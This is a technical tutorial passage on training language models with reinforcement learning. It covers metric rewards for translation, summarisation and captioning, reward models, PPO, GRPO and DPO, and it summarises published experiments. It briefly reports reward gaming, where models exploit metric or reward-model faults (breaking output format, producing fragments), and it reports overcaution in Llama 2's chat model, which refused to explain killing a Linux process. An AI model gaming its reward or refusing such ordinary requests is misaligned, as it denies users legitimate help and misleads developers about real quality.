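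Starting from a competent model creates a new risk, which is that RL damages what the model already does well. A KL penalty discourages this by charging the model for moving away from its starting point $p_0$:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[s(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)$$

The DPO loss is derived from the same objective. In RL, the penalty amounts to subtracting β log(*p*/*p*₀) from each output's score, where *p* is the output's current probability and *p*₀ is its probability at the start. With β at 0.05, an output that has become ten times as probable loses 0.12, which is a lot on BLEU's scale of 0 to 1.

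### One step of GRPO

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually trains a second network to predict scores and uses its predictions as the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same input and uses the group's average score. It also divides by the group's standard deviation. The result for each output is its advantage:

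$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}{\text{std}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}$$

Suppose a model writes four translations of a sentence, with BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.112.

| Output | BLEU | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −0.15 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.34 |

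Training then makes C and D more probable and A and B less so, with D and A getting three times the push of the other two. (Software that calculates the standard deviation by dividing by three instead of four gives ±1.16 and ±0.39.)

If all four translations had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the sentence. This happens often when a model is so confident that its samples are nearly identical. But tiny differences count as much as large ones. Scores of 0.250, 0.251, 0.252 and 0.253, which no reader could tell apart in quality, produce the same advantages as those in the table.

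The full objective, as Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) give it in *MT-R1-Zero*, a study of GRPO for translation, also limits how far one batch of samples can move the model:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

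$p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the samples. At the first update every ratio ρ is 1, so the step is an ordinary policy gradient weighted by the advantages. Clipping takes effect if training reuses the batch for more updates. With ε at 0.2, raising D's probability by more than 20% does not improve the objective further, and neither does lowering A's by more than 20%.

### The first gains

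Ranzato and colleagues called their method MIXER. It starts with likelihood training, then applies RL to only the last two or three words of each text while the earlier words still use the likelihood loss. The RL part gradually grows until it covers the whole text. These were the results with greedy decoding:

| Task | Metric | Likelihood | Likelihood, with the model's own words mixed in | MIXER |
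|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

The middle method sometimes gives the model its own previous word instead of the reference's, but still trains it to predict the next reference word. This addresses exposure bias without using the metric as a reward. In translation it gained 2.38 BLEU points, compared with MIXER's 2.99, so most of MIXER's gain may not have required BLEU as a reward. It lowered the score for headlines, where the reward seems to have mattered more.

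The headline models' scores also depended heavily on which metric was used as the reward. Training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80, while training on BLEU raised BLEU to 9.32 and also raised ROUGE-2 to 15.1.

Rennie and colleagues simplified the method with self-critical training, which uses the score of the model's greedy output as the baseline. Training makes samples that score above the greedy output more probable and those that score below it less probable. They trained image captioning models on CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption's phrases with those in several human captions. CIDEr rose from 90.9 to 106.3, compared with 104.9 for MIXER. A stronger set of models raised the best result on the task's public leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7. Beam search had improved the likelihood-trained model by 3.1 points but added nothing after self-critical training, presumably because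 that training had already optimised the greedy output.

They also trained the same model on each of four metrics in turn. The table shows how many points each score gained or lost compared with likelihood training:

| Trained on | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
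| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each model scored higher than the others on the metric it was trained on. Training on CIDEr improved all four scores, which makes a real improvement more plausible, while training on METEOR lowered the other three. When CIDEr didn't count the end-of-sentence marker as a word, training on it produced fragments such as "with a" and "and a".

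These gains were over models that were weak by later standards. By 2021, likelihood training alone scored above 33 BLEU on the same collection of translated talks where MIXER had reached 20.73. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) still reported competitive results on large datasets by carefully tuning the baseline and reward and adding monolingual text. But the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded that RL rarely improved strong systems, and noted that human raters saw no benefit from the BLEU gains RL produced in Google's 2016 system.

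### Does the reward cause the gain?

A policy gradient can only reinforce outputs that the model samples, and a trained model mostly samples outputs it already assigns high probability. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) therefore suspected that RL was mainly making already likely outputs more likely, whatever the reward.

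The first experiment simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715, using starting probabilities from a real translation model. One word received the highest reward, the ten words the model initially ranked as most probable received half as much, and the rest received nothing. Training moved the highest-reward word to the top if it started in second place, but not within 100,000 steps if it started in third or fourth. In a real model, when the reference word wasn't ranked first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

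Choshen and colleagues then trained a German–English model with BLEU as the reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they gave every output a reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72. In expectation, a constant reward should change nothing, for the same reason that a baseline changes nothing. But each update still raises the probability of whatever the model just sampled, which is usually a word it already preferred. The models did become more confident, and the researchers concluded that this might explain the gain. They also suggested that where RL does reorder the model's top few choices, reranking might do so more easily.

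Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test under two conditions. In both, the model learned from BLEU scores on German–English talks. One model had already been trained on those same talks, and the other had been trained on a general translation dataset. The table gives BLEU with a beam of five:

| Training | Already trained on talks | New to talks |
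|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward with an average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| SFT on the references | – | 29.38 |

The constant reward didn't help in either condition. It made the model new to talks more confident in its top choices than any BLEU reward did, but didn't improve BLEU, so sharpening can't explain that model's gains from the BLEU rewards. Subtracting a baseline from the BLEU reward nearly doubled the benefit, perhaps because training could then make bad outputs less likely as well as good ones more likely.

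Both papers found gains of only about half a BLEU point at most when the model had already learned from similar data. Choshen and colleagues' doubts are reasonable in that case, even though Kiegeland and Kreutzer couldn't reproduce the benefit of a constant reward. The reward clearly mattered when the model had more to learn.

But SFT on the references scored 2.3 BLEU higher than the best method that learned only from scores. A reference specifies every word of a good answer, while a score is a single number. Kiegeland and Kreutzer wanted to know whether a model could learn from scores alone, not whether it could beat SFT. They see RL as mainly useful where scores are available but references aren't.

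### BLEU as a reward for instruction following

BLEU seems a poor reward for a chatbot, because good answers to the same question can share few words. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first checked how well BLEU matches the choices of real users. They took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, and left out ties. The prompts had no reference answers, so the researchers had other models write some.

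| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer one | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from a leading model | over 72% for the best |
| BLEU, five references from leading models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

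The paper gives both figures for the larger reward model. BLEU agreed with human preference nearly as often as models trained to predict it, though on this data length alone gives much of the same agreement. BLEU also needed references of a suitable length. The references from Gemini 2.5 Pro were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and agreement fell to 69.5%. BLEU did worst on mathematics, where the same solution can be written in many ways.

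For training, Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, that already had reference answers. They had the untrained model answer each one and kept the 5,000 answers with the lowest BLEU as the hardest prompts. GRPO then trained the model for one epoch on those prompts, with eight answers per prompt and BLEU against the reference as the reward. They compared the result with SFT on the same 5,000 examples and with GRPO using the 8-billion-parameter reward model. The scores below are averages over four instruction-following benchmarks with a language model as judge:

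| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama: initial SFT only) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one epoch | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |

The BLEU reward beat one epoch of SFT on both Qwen models but lost to it on Llama. When SFT ran for as many steps as GRPO, it beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. An SFT step also takes less computation than a GRPO step because it generates no text. Anyone with these references could therefore get at least as good a benchmark score on Qwen by training on them for longer. Chang and colleagues point out that there is no perfectly fair way to match the two methods, but the result fits Kiegeland and Kreutzer's.

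The evidence better supports the narrower claim that BLEU can replace a reward model when references exist. The two rewards gave similar results on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, though the reward model led by 2.4 points on Qwen2.5-3B. BLEU takes about a fiftieth of the time to compute. Random rewards barely improved the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains from BLEU weren't just a side effect of RL.

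Two co-authors compared 120 answers from the larger Qwen model under each reward, without knowing which reward had been used. They rated the BLEU version at least as good as the reward-model version in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. These figures include ties, and the two annotators agreed only moderately, so the results show only that the methods were roughly comparable. No human evaluation compared either version with SFT. On an automatic test of factual accuracy, the BLEU version scored 2.0 and 3.7 points higher than the reward-model version on two datasets and tied with it on a third.

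The choice of prompts made a large difference. Training on only 1,000 examples gave an average of 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest, which was slightly below the untrained model. Perhaps the model's answers to easy prompts already matched the references so closely that GRPO was amplifying trivial differences among those answers.

Doing SFT before GRPO made the Qwen models worse, although Llama needed it to handle chat prompts. But in the first section's experiment that rewarded similarity in meaning, SFT followed by RL worked best on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The data and rewards differed, so a developer would have to try RL both with and without SFT first.

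### Mixed rewards in translation

In translation, the most informative comparison of rewards comes from Feng and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5 models directly with GRPO, without SFT, on 13,130 examples of translation between English and Chinese. The reward was BLEU, a reference-free COMETKiwi, or the sum of the two. These are the results for English to Chinese with 7 billion parameters:

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
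|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on COMETKiwi alone lowered BLEU by 8 points, and training on BLEU alone barely improved the neural metrics. The model trained on the combined reward kept all of the BLEU gain and most of the neural gains. Feng and colleagues report that its average over the three metrics is slightly higher than GPT-4o's, but two of the three metrics were part of the reward and the third is related to one of them. Without human ratings, the comparison is weak evidence of which model translates better.

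SFT on the same data scored about 2 points lower than RL on both neural metrics for English to Chinese, with similar gaps on most other language pairs. This result is more favourable to RL than the one in *BLEUBERI*, though the evaluation again used metrics close to the reward. Which reward the RL models used is also unclear, because the paper describes it as COMETKiwi alone but one model's scores match those of the combined reward. Having the model reason before translating made almost no difference, whereas forced reasoning in *BLEUBERI* lowered the benchmark average from 45.3 to 38.6.

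Developers of large translation systems have also settled on mixed rewards. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, began with BLEU and chrF++ and ended with half chrF++ and half MetricX. ChrF++ is a version of chrF that also counts words. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) combines XCOMET, a language model's rating and a reward for translating important terms correctly. It also penalizes repetition, because outputs tended to become repetitive late in training. Its successor, *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), replaces the single overall rating with a language model's scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency, cultural fit and readability. Human raters preferred the smaller HY-MT1.5 model to five commercial translation services, but that model had also gone through several other training stages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL.

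A learned metric can also be the wrong reward for a particular kind of text. *DeepTrans* (2025), a paper on literary translation, argues against training on COMET because the metric evaluates literary text poorly.

### Summaries and the problem of length

Before the current language models, work on summarisation often used ROUGE as the reward, sometimes mixed with the likelihood loss, as Paulus and colleagues did. In *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, Solway (2024) derived the reward from the references less directly, by training a model to tell real summaries from five kinds of bad output, including shuffled words, summaries of other texts and repetitive endings. The first model's scores, with a penalty for every token beyond the reference's length, were then used as the reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO.

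On one-sentence news summaries, ROUGE-1 was 0.26 after SFT and 0.39 after RL. But the SFT model's summaries were on average 42 words too long, and when Solway deleted everything after the first line break, its score rose to 0.40. On a collection of summarised chats, the SFT model scored 0.46, the RL model scored 0.50, and the SFT model with the same truncation also scored 0.50. RL had mostly taught the model when to stop, and truncating the output with one line of code worked just as well on this data. Checking for such simple faults takes minutes and should come before any RL.

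### Choosing the settings

If good references exist, SFT for more epochs is the first thing to try, with the checkpoint chosen by output quality. RL on a metric makes more sense when there are many inputs but few references and a reference-free metric works well, or when longer SFT has stopped helping.

For translation, the evidence favours a reward that combines an overlap metric with a learned one. If the two are weighted equally, the metric that varies more has more influence. For example, if BLEU varies by 0.10 between the outputs in a group and COMET by only 0.01, their sum will rank the outputs almost entirely by BLEU. Rescaling each metric by its typical spread avoids this. Evaluation should also include at least one unrelated metric that isn't part of the reward.

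A badly formatted output has to receive a lower reward than the worst correctly formatted one. *R1-T1* (2025), which used COMET as a reward, warns that the model may otherwise break the format to avoid a low translation score. Feng and colleagues gave −3 for a wrong format and at least 1 for a correct one.

A group size of eight is a reasonable default, since both Feng and colleagues and *BLEUBERI* used it, but neither tested other sizes. Very small groups lose information. With two outputs, for example, the advantages are always 1 and −1, however far apart the scores are. Larger groups distinguish more finely between outputs, but the compute needed for generation grows in proportion to group size. With groups of eight, 5,000 prompts require 40,000 outputs.

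Before training, it helps to sample several outputs for each prompt and discard prompts whose outputs score about the same. With BLEU as the reward, prompts with low initial scores are the most useful, but some will score low only because their references are bad, so someone should read a sample of these prompts. Prompt wording should also vary. In *Omnilingual MT*, training on a few fixed templates improved results on similar prompts but not on others.

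The right KL weight depends on the starting model. Feng and colleagues started from pretrained models and set it to zero. In their comparison, a weight of 0.01 restricted the length of the responses but made little difference to the gain in translation quality. *Omnilingual MT* started from SFT models and used a penalty to keep them close to their starting point. It also reports that SFT had left too little variety in the samples for standard GRPO to learn well. A small penalty is therefore sensible after SFT, especially if the model has other abilities to protect. A higher sampling temperature may restore some variety.

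The training reward is a bad guide to when to stop, because it can keep rising after the outputs have stopped improving. Developers should save checkpoints often and score each one with the held-out metric, and also measure the average length of its outputs and how often they repeat themselves. Feng and colleagues saw much of their improvement within the first 400 steps. If the reward is still rising but the held-out metric has levelled off, developers should compare the latest outputs with those from an earlier checkpoint before continuing training.

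## Training on human preferences

A metric is only worth using as a reward if it tracks quality, and for many tasks no formula does. Nobody has a rule that scores how helpful an answer is, or how well a summary conveys a rambling post. But people can read two outputs and say which is better, and a developer can train on those choices. The usual procedure starts from an SFT model:

1. Generate two or more outputs for each of many inputs, and have people choose between them.
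2. Train a reward model to predict their choices.
3. Train the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly, typically with the policy gradient and KL penalty from the previous section.

The developer can then collect comparisons on the improved model's outputs and repeat the steps.

### Turning choices into a score

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. The developer replaces the layer that produces next-token probabilities with one that produces a single number, *r*, for a whole output. The Bradley–Terry model, which also appears in the derivation of DPO, turns the difference between two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers one output to the other. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the person actually made:

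$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores two summaries of a post at 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that a person will choose the higher-scoring summary 69% of the time. If the person chooses that summary, the loss is 0.37, and training pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.31. If the person chooses the other summary, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores towards each other with a strength of 0.69.

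Training a model to predict human preferences is still likelihood training. It uses the same log loss as SFT, but the model learns to predict which of two finished texts a person will choose, rather than the next token. Only the difference between the two texts' scores affects the loss, so adding 10 to every score would not change the loss.

Ranking several outputs at once yields more comparison pairs for the same amount of reading. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one pass over the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting.

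### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this procedure on GPT-3-style models. Their data came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned models on them. They then collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, trained reward models, and optimised the fine-tuned models with PPO.

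The researchers put much of their work into the comparisons. In an earlier project, the paid labellers had judged something different from what the researchers meant by quality, and the model learned the labellers' standard. In this project, the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions and monitored their choices. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of pairs, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

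In the final evaluation, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised fine-tuned model ten times as large, the figure was only 43%. These figures come from comparing each model's summaries with the posters', not with each other. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter one.

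The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, which people tend to prefer because they cover more. To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that uses the two systems and the ratio of their summaries' lengths to predict which summary a person will choose. With the lengths set equal in this model, the larger feedback model still beat the references about 65% of the time, but length explained about a third of its advantage over the SFT model of the same size.

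They also checked how often various measures picked the summary that a labeller preferred. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model:

| Measure | SFT, 1.3 billion | SFT, 6.7 billion | Human feedback, 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
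| Log-probability under the 6.7-billion SFT model | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |

On the feedback model's summaries, ROUGE agreed with labellers no more often than chance, and log-probability did slightly worse. Log-probability did badly partly because every extra token lowers it. It picked the longer summary in only 26–30% of pairs, so an average per token might have done better. The reward model agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did. Both rates fell on the feedback model's summaries, presumably because those summaries were closer in quality.

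Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE and the reward model as targets by sampling up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the smaller SFT model and picking the one each measure scored highest. They then asked people how the chosen summaries compared with the references. Quality peaked at a smaller number of samples with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. The experiment tested reranking rather than RL, but it is direct human evidence that the reward model was the better target. Training on feedback also slightly lowered ROUGE with greedy decoding, so a developer choosing between the models by ROUGE would have kept the SFT model.

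The reward model also had faults. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63–66% of the time (the paper gives two figures). The smaller reward model usually gave a higher score to a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. When the KL penalty was too weak, the reward kept rising while people liked the summaries less (see the next section).

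In the experiment on news articles, labellers rated CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries lower than text copied from the article. The references scored 5.54 out of 7, and the article's first three sentences scored 6.23. The copied text was longer, but it still scored slightly higher after a correction for length. The researchers reread 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the copied text. In 13, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. BRIO's ROUGE gains, described earlier, came partly from this dataset, where a model that imitated the references perfectly would be rated lower than one that copied the first three sentences.

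Stiennon and colleagues did not compare their RL model with an SFT model trained on good summaries that the same labellers had spent the same amount of time writing. They lacked the resources to do so, since collecting the preferences took thousands of hours of labellers' time and RL on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. Some of the gain over SFT may therefore come from better human data rather than a better objective.

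### Following instructions

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to the requests customers sent to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked model outputs on another 33,000 prompts. The team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings, then used PPO to train the language models, called InstructGPT, on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

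Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had no instruction training, so these results combine the effects of SFT and preference training. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model is a better test of preference training, and labellers preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time.

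Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model hadn't just learned one team's tastes. Similarly, reward models predicted the choices of the people whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 69.6%.

Preference training also made the models worse at some other tasks, including reading comprehension and French–English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of this decline, without lowering the human ratings, by mixing in updates that raised the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text.

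Both projects are over, but much of their procedure is still used. Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers of the most capable models nearly always train a reward model and then optimise against it with newly generated outputs. Developers now often use GRPO or an online form of DPO instead of PPO. Language models now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make, and for mathematics and code an automatic check of the answer can replace the reward model.

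### Why not just make the preferred answers more likely?

DPO works *offline*, on a fixed set of preference pairs. In *online* training, the model keeps generating new outputs, and a reward model trained on the same pairs scores them. Online training seems wasteful because it adds no information about people's preferences.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, fitting a language model or a reward model to the pairs gives the same result. Their proof uses the same link as the DPO loss, that a reward and the best language model for it predict the same human choices. The conditions are that the available language models and reward models match up in this way, and that training finds the best of each.

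Practice turned out differently. The researchers trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, on Stiennon and colleagues' data. To keep the comparison fair, they used the DPO loss and the same settings throughout. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The later version of the paper by Swamy and colleagues gives these win rates against the human references, with GPT-4o as the judge:

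| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the SFT model scored about 6 points higher than offline DPO at both sizes with the same number of training steps, but it needed extra computation to generate and rank the summaries. Offline DPO scored about 24 points higher than SFT, which was most of the total improvement.

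Swamy and colleagues' explanation, mentioned earlier, is that judging text is often simpler than generating it. If the reward model learns a fairly simple rule for telling good summaries from bad ones, optimising against it restricts the search to language models that are best under some simple rule. Offline training has no such restriction, so a model can fit the preference pairs in many more ways without learning what people want.

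Using log-probabilities as a reward, as DPO does, doesn't avoid this problem. A reward model scores the finished text, whereas a language model has to score each token before the rest exists. Each token's score must therefore reflect all the ways the text might continue, which is harder to learn. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences better than one built from token probabilities when both were trained from the same starting model on the same preference pairs.

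They tested several other explanations for the gap. Both methods used the same KL penalty, so a difference there can't account for it. Adding prompts until there was nearly three times as much online data hardly helped, though it should have if extra samples simply made the search easier. Online training still improved on offline DPO when every training pair came from one SFT model, which counts against the idea that the gap arises because reward models benefit more from varied data.

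The simplicity explanation also makes predictions. If judging is easy, a small reward model should do, and one much smaller than the language model did indeed pick summaries about as well as one of equal size. The advantage should also disappear when judging is no simpler than generating, which the researchers tested in two ways:

- They asked for summaries of only two words, where there is little to plan. Online training then added about one percentage point at most.
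- They used ROUGE-L in place of human preference. A reward model can predict ROUGE-L exactly only if it has memorised the reference summaries, and a model that had memorised them could just write them out. Online training added nothing, though another epoch of offline DPO helped slightly.

The ROUGE-L result suggests that preference training is a poor way to raise overlap with references. SFT uses the references directly, and in the previous section longer SFT often did as well as RL on BLEU. However, the theory predicts that offline training should catch up given enough data, but the gap stayed roughly constant at every amount tested. These results also come from small models and one summarisation dataset, with GPT-4o used in place of people.

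### When offline training is enough

Other studies have found that offline methods, or even SFT on the preferred answers, work as well as online RL. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tried to explain the conflicting results with toy problems, synthetic language tasks and two instruction-following datasets. They separated two factors that earlier comparisons had often mixed up: whether a method trains on the model's own new outputs, and whether it lowers the probability of bad outputs as well as raising that of good ones. Plain likelihood training on good answers does neither. They found that each factor helped, and that combining them helped most.

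How much it helps to sample answers and push down the bad ones depends on how often the SFT model already writes the best answers. Suppose people want two-sentence answers. If the SFT model already writes them a third of the time, raising the likelihood of the preferred answers in a fixed dataset may be enough. If it writes them once in a thousand times, likelihood training shifts probability slowly, because it spreads probability over all the good answers at once. Sampling and pushing down the bad answers concentrates probability on one kind of good answer sooner.

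This is compatible with most of what Swamy and colleagues found. Both of their methods used the DPO loss, which already lowers the probability of the rejected output, so that effect can't explain the online advantage. The two groups disagree over the value of new samples. Tajwar and colleagues credit the sampling itself, while Swamy and colleagues credit the reward model that scores the samples. The experiment with extra prompts supports the reward-model explanation, though it shows only that more samples added little once there were already many.

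### A better reward without a better model

Developers can easily trust a reward model's score too much because it is meant to measure quality. Lambert and Calandra (2023) argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward-model training, language-model training and final evaluation have three different objectives, and that developers too readily assume they improve together. A reward model can be accurate on held-out preference pairs and still be a poor target for optimisation. The language model can also earn more reward without doing better in evaluation, and the evaluation may not resemble what users ask for.

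One of their examples is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a running program. They attribute such failures to RL exploiting reward models that overvalue certain phrases, such as safety warnings. They add that a mismatch is more likely to go unnoticed with reward than with next-token loss, because many developers treat reward as a direct measure of how good a chatbot is, while few treat loss that way.

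This position paper has no experiments showing how often this happens. It puts the accuracy of typical reward models at 60–75%, which is less bad than it sounds, because Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The more serious problem is that accuracy is an average over the test pairs. A reward model that judges ordinary answers correctly but overrates answers full of safety warnings may still have high accuracy, and RL will steer the language model towards those overrated answers.

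DPO removes one of the three gaps because the language model also serves as the reward model. The comparisons may still misrepresent what users want, and the final test may still measure something else.

Swamy and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results from a comparison of three kinds of reward model: an ordinary reward model, one built from token probabilities, and the one implied by DPO. The better a kind predicted held-out preferences, the better the summaries it picked from a large set of samples. With enough samples, ranking the three by held-out performance gave the same order as ranking them by summary quality. Held-out performance can therefore be a useful guide when choosing between reward models. But the comparison covered only three kinds of model on one task, and picking from samples exploits a reward model's errors less than long RL training does.

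### When preferred answers become too likely

DPO can make the preferred answer less probable, which many developers regard as a defect. Meta and NVIDIA, for instance, added an SFT term on the preferred answers to prevent this when training Llama 3.1 and Nemotron. In 2024, researchers at Cohere and University College London asked whether keeping that probability high helps.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related losses, each at six settings. Throughout training they measured the likelihood of held-out preferred answers and an estimated probability of beating GPT-3.5-Turbo on 433 varied prompts. The best models usually had likelihoods in the middle of the range, and a curve with a single bend fitted the results with about 25% less error than a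 straight line. A wider gap between the likelihoods of preferred and rejected answers didn't reliably help. With DPO, the largest gaps were associated with worse outputs after about 1,000 steps. Answer length had no clear relationship with likelihood, so it doesn't explain the pattern.

Higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts on two question-answering tests. Somewhat lower likelihood was associated with more varied text, which seemed to help on open-ended prompts. The preferred answer in a pair is only the better of two, so a model that sticks closely to it may miss answers that are better than both. Adding the SFT term made a difference only when it changed the likelihood. It could raise a likelihood that was too low, but it could also push the likelihood too high.

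Shi and colleagues suggest two warning signs that the likelihood has fallen too far, both based on the ten most probable next tokens. The first is a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread among those tokens. Entropy rises at first during DPO training, as alternatives to the preferred wording become more probable. If it then starts to fall, some of those alternatives have become more probable than the preferred wording, and the win rate often peaked at about the same point. The second sign is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability. Sampling then draws unlikely tokens more often, and the model may start mixing languages.

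These signs are easy to monitor because they don't require a judge. But the study used a private reward model instead of human raters to judge the outputs, so the best level of likelihood may differ for human readers.

More recent work suggests that likelihood and quality don't have to conflict. Jelassi and colleagues' energy-based fine-tuning, described earlier, improved on SFT in both programming and held-out loss. But it used reference texts rather than preference pairs, so it remains unclear whether preference training can do the same.

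### Planning a preference run

The comparisons matter most because their faults affect every later step. Before paying for thousands of comparisons, a developer should personally label a hundred or so pairs and check how often the hired labellers agree. Low agreement may mean that the instructions are vague, which is much easier to fix at this stage. Both outputs in a pair should normally come from the model that is about to be trained, to avoid the problem that arose with CPO in translation when people had written all the chosen outputs.

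Offline DPO is a sensible first training run, since it generated no text during training and still produced most of the gain in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. The same preference pairs can then train a reward model. Researchers can test this model much more cheaply than by running RL if they use it to select from a few dozen outputs per prompt and ask people whether they like the selected outputs. If people like them, a round of online DPO needs no new human labels. If not, more optimisation against that reward model will probably make the outputs worse, and the money is better spent on new comparisons that cover its errors.

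The final evaluation should compare the new model directly with the SFT model, using new prompts and labellers who didn't supply the training data. It should also correct for length, because otherwise a developer can spend months training a model that wins only by writing longer answers.

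## Telling a real gain from a gamed metric

Training a model on a metric nearly always raises the model's score on that metric. The outputs may have improved, or the model may have learned to write text that the metric scores too highly. Often both happen, and the developer needs to know how much of the rise reflects an improvement that readers would notice.

### Two early cases

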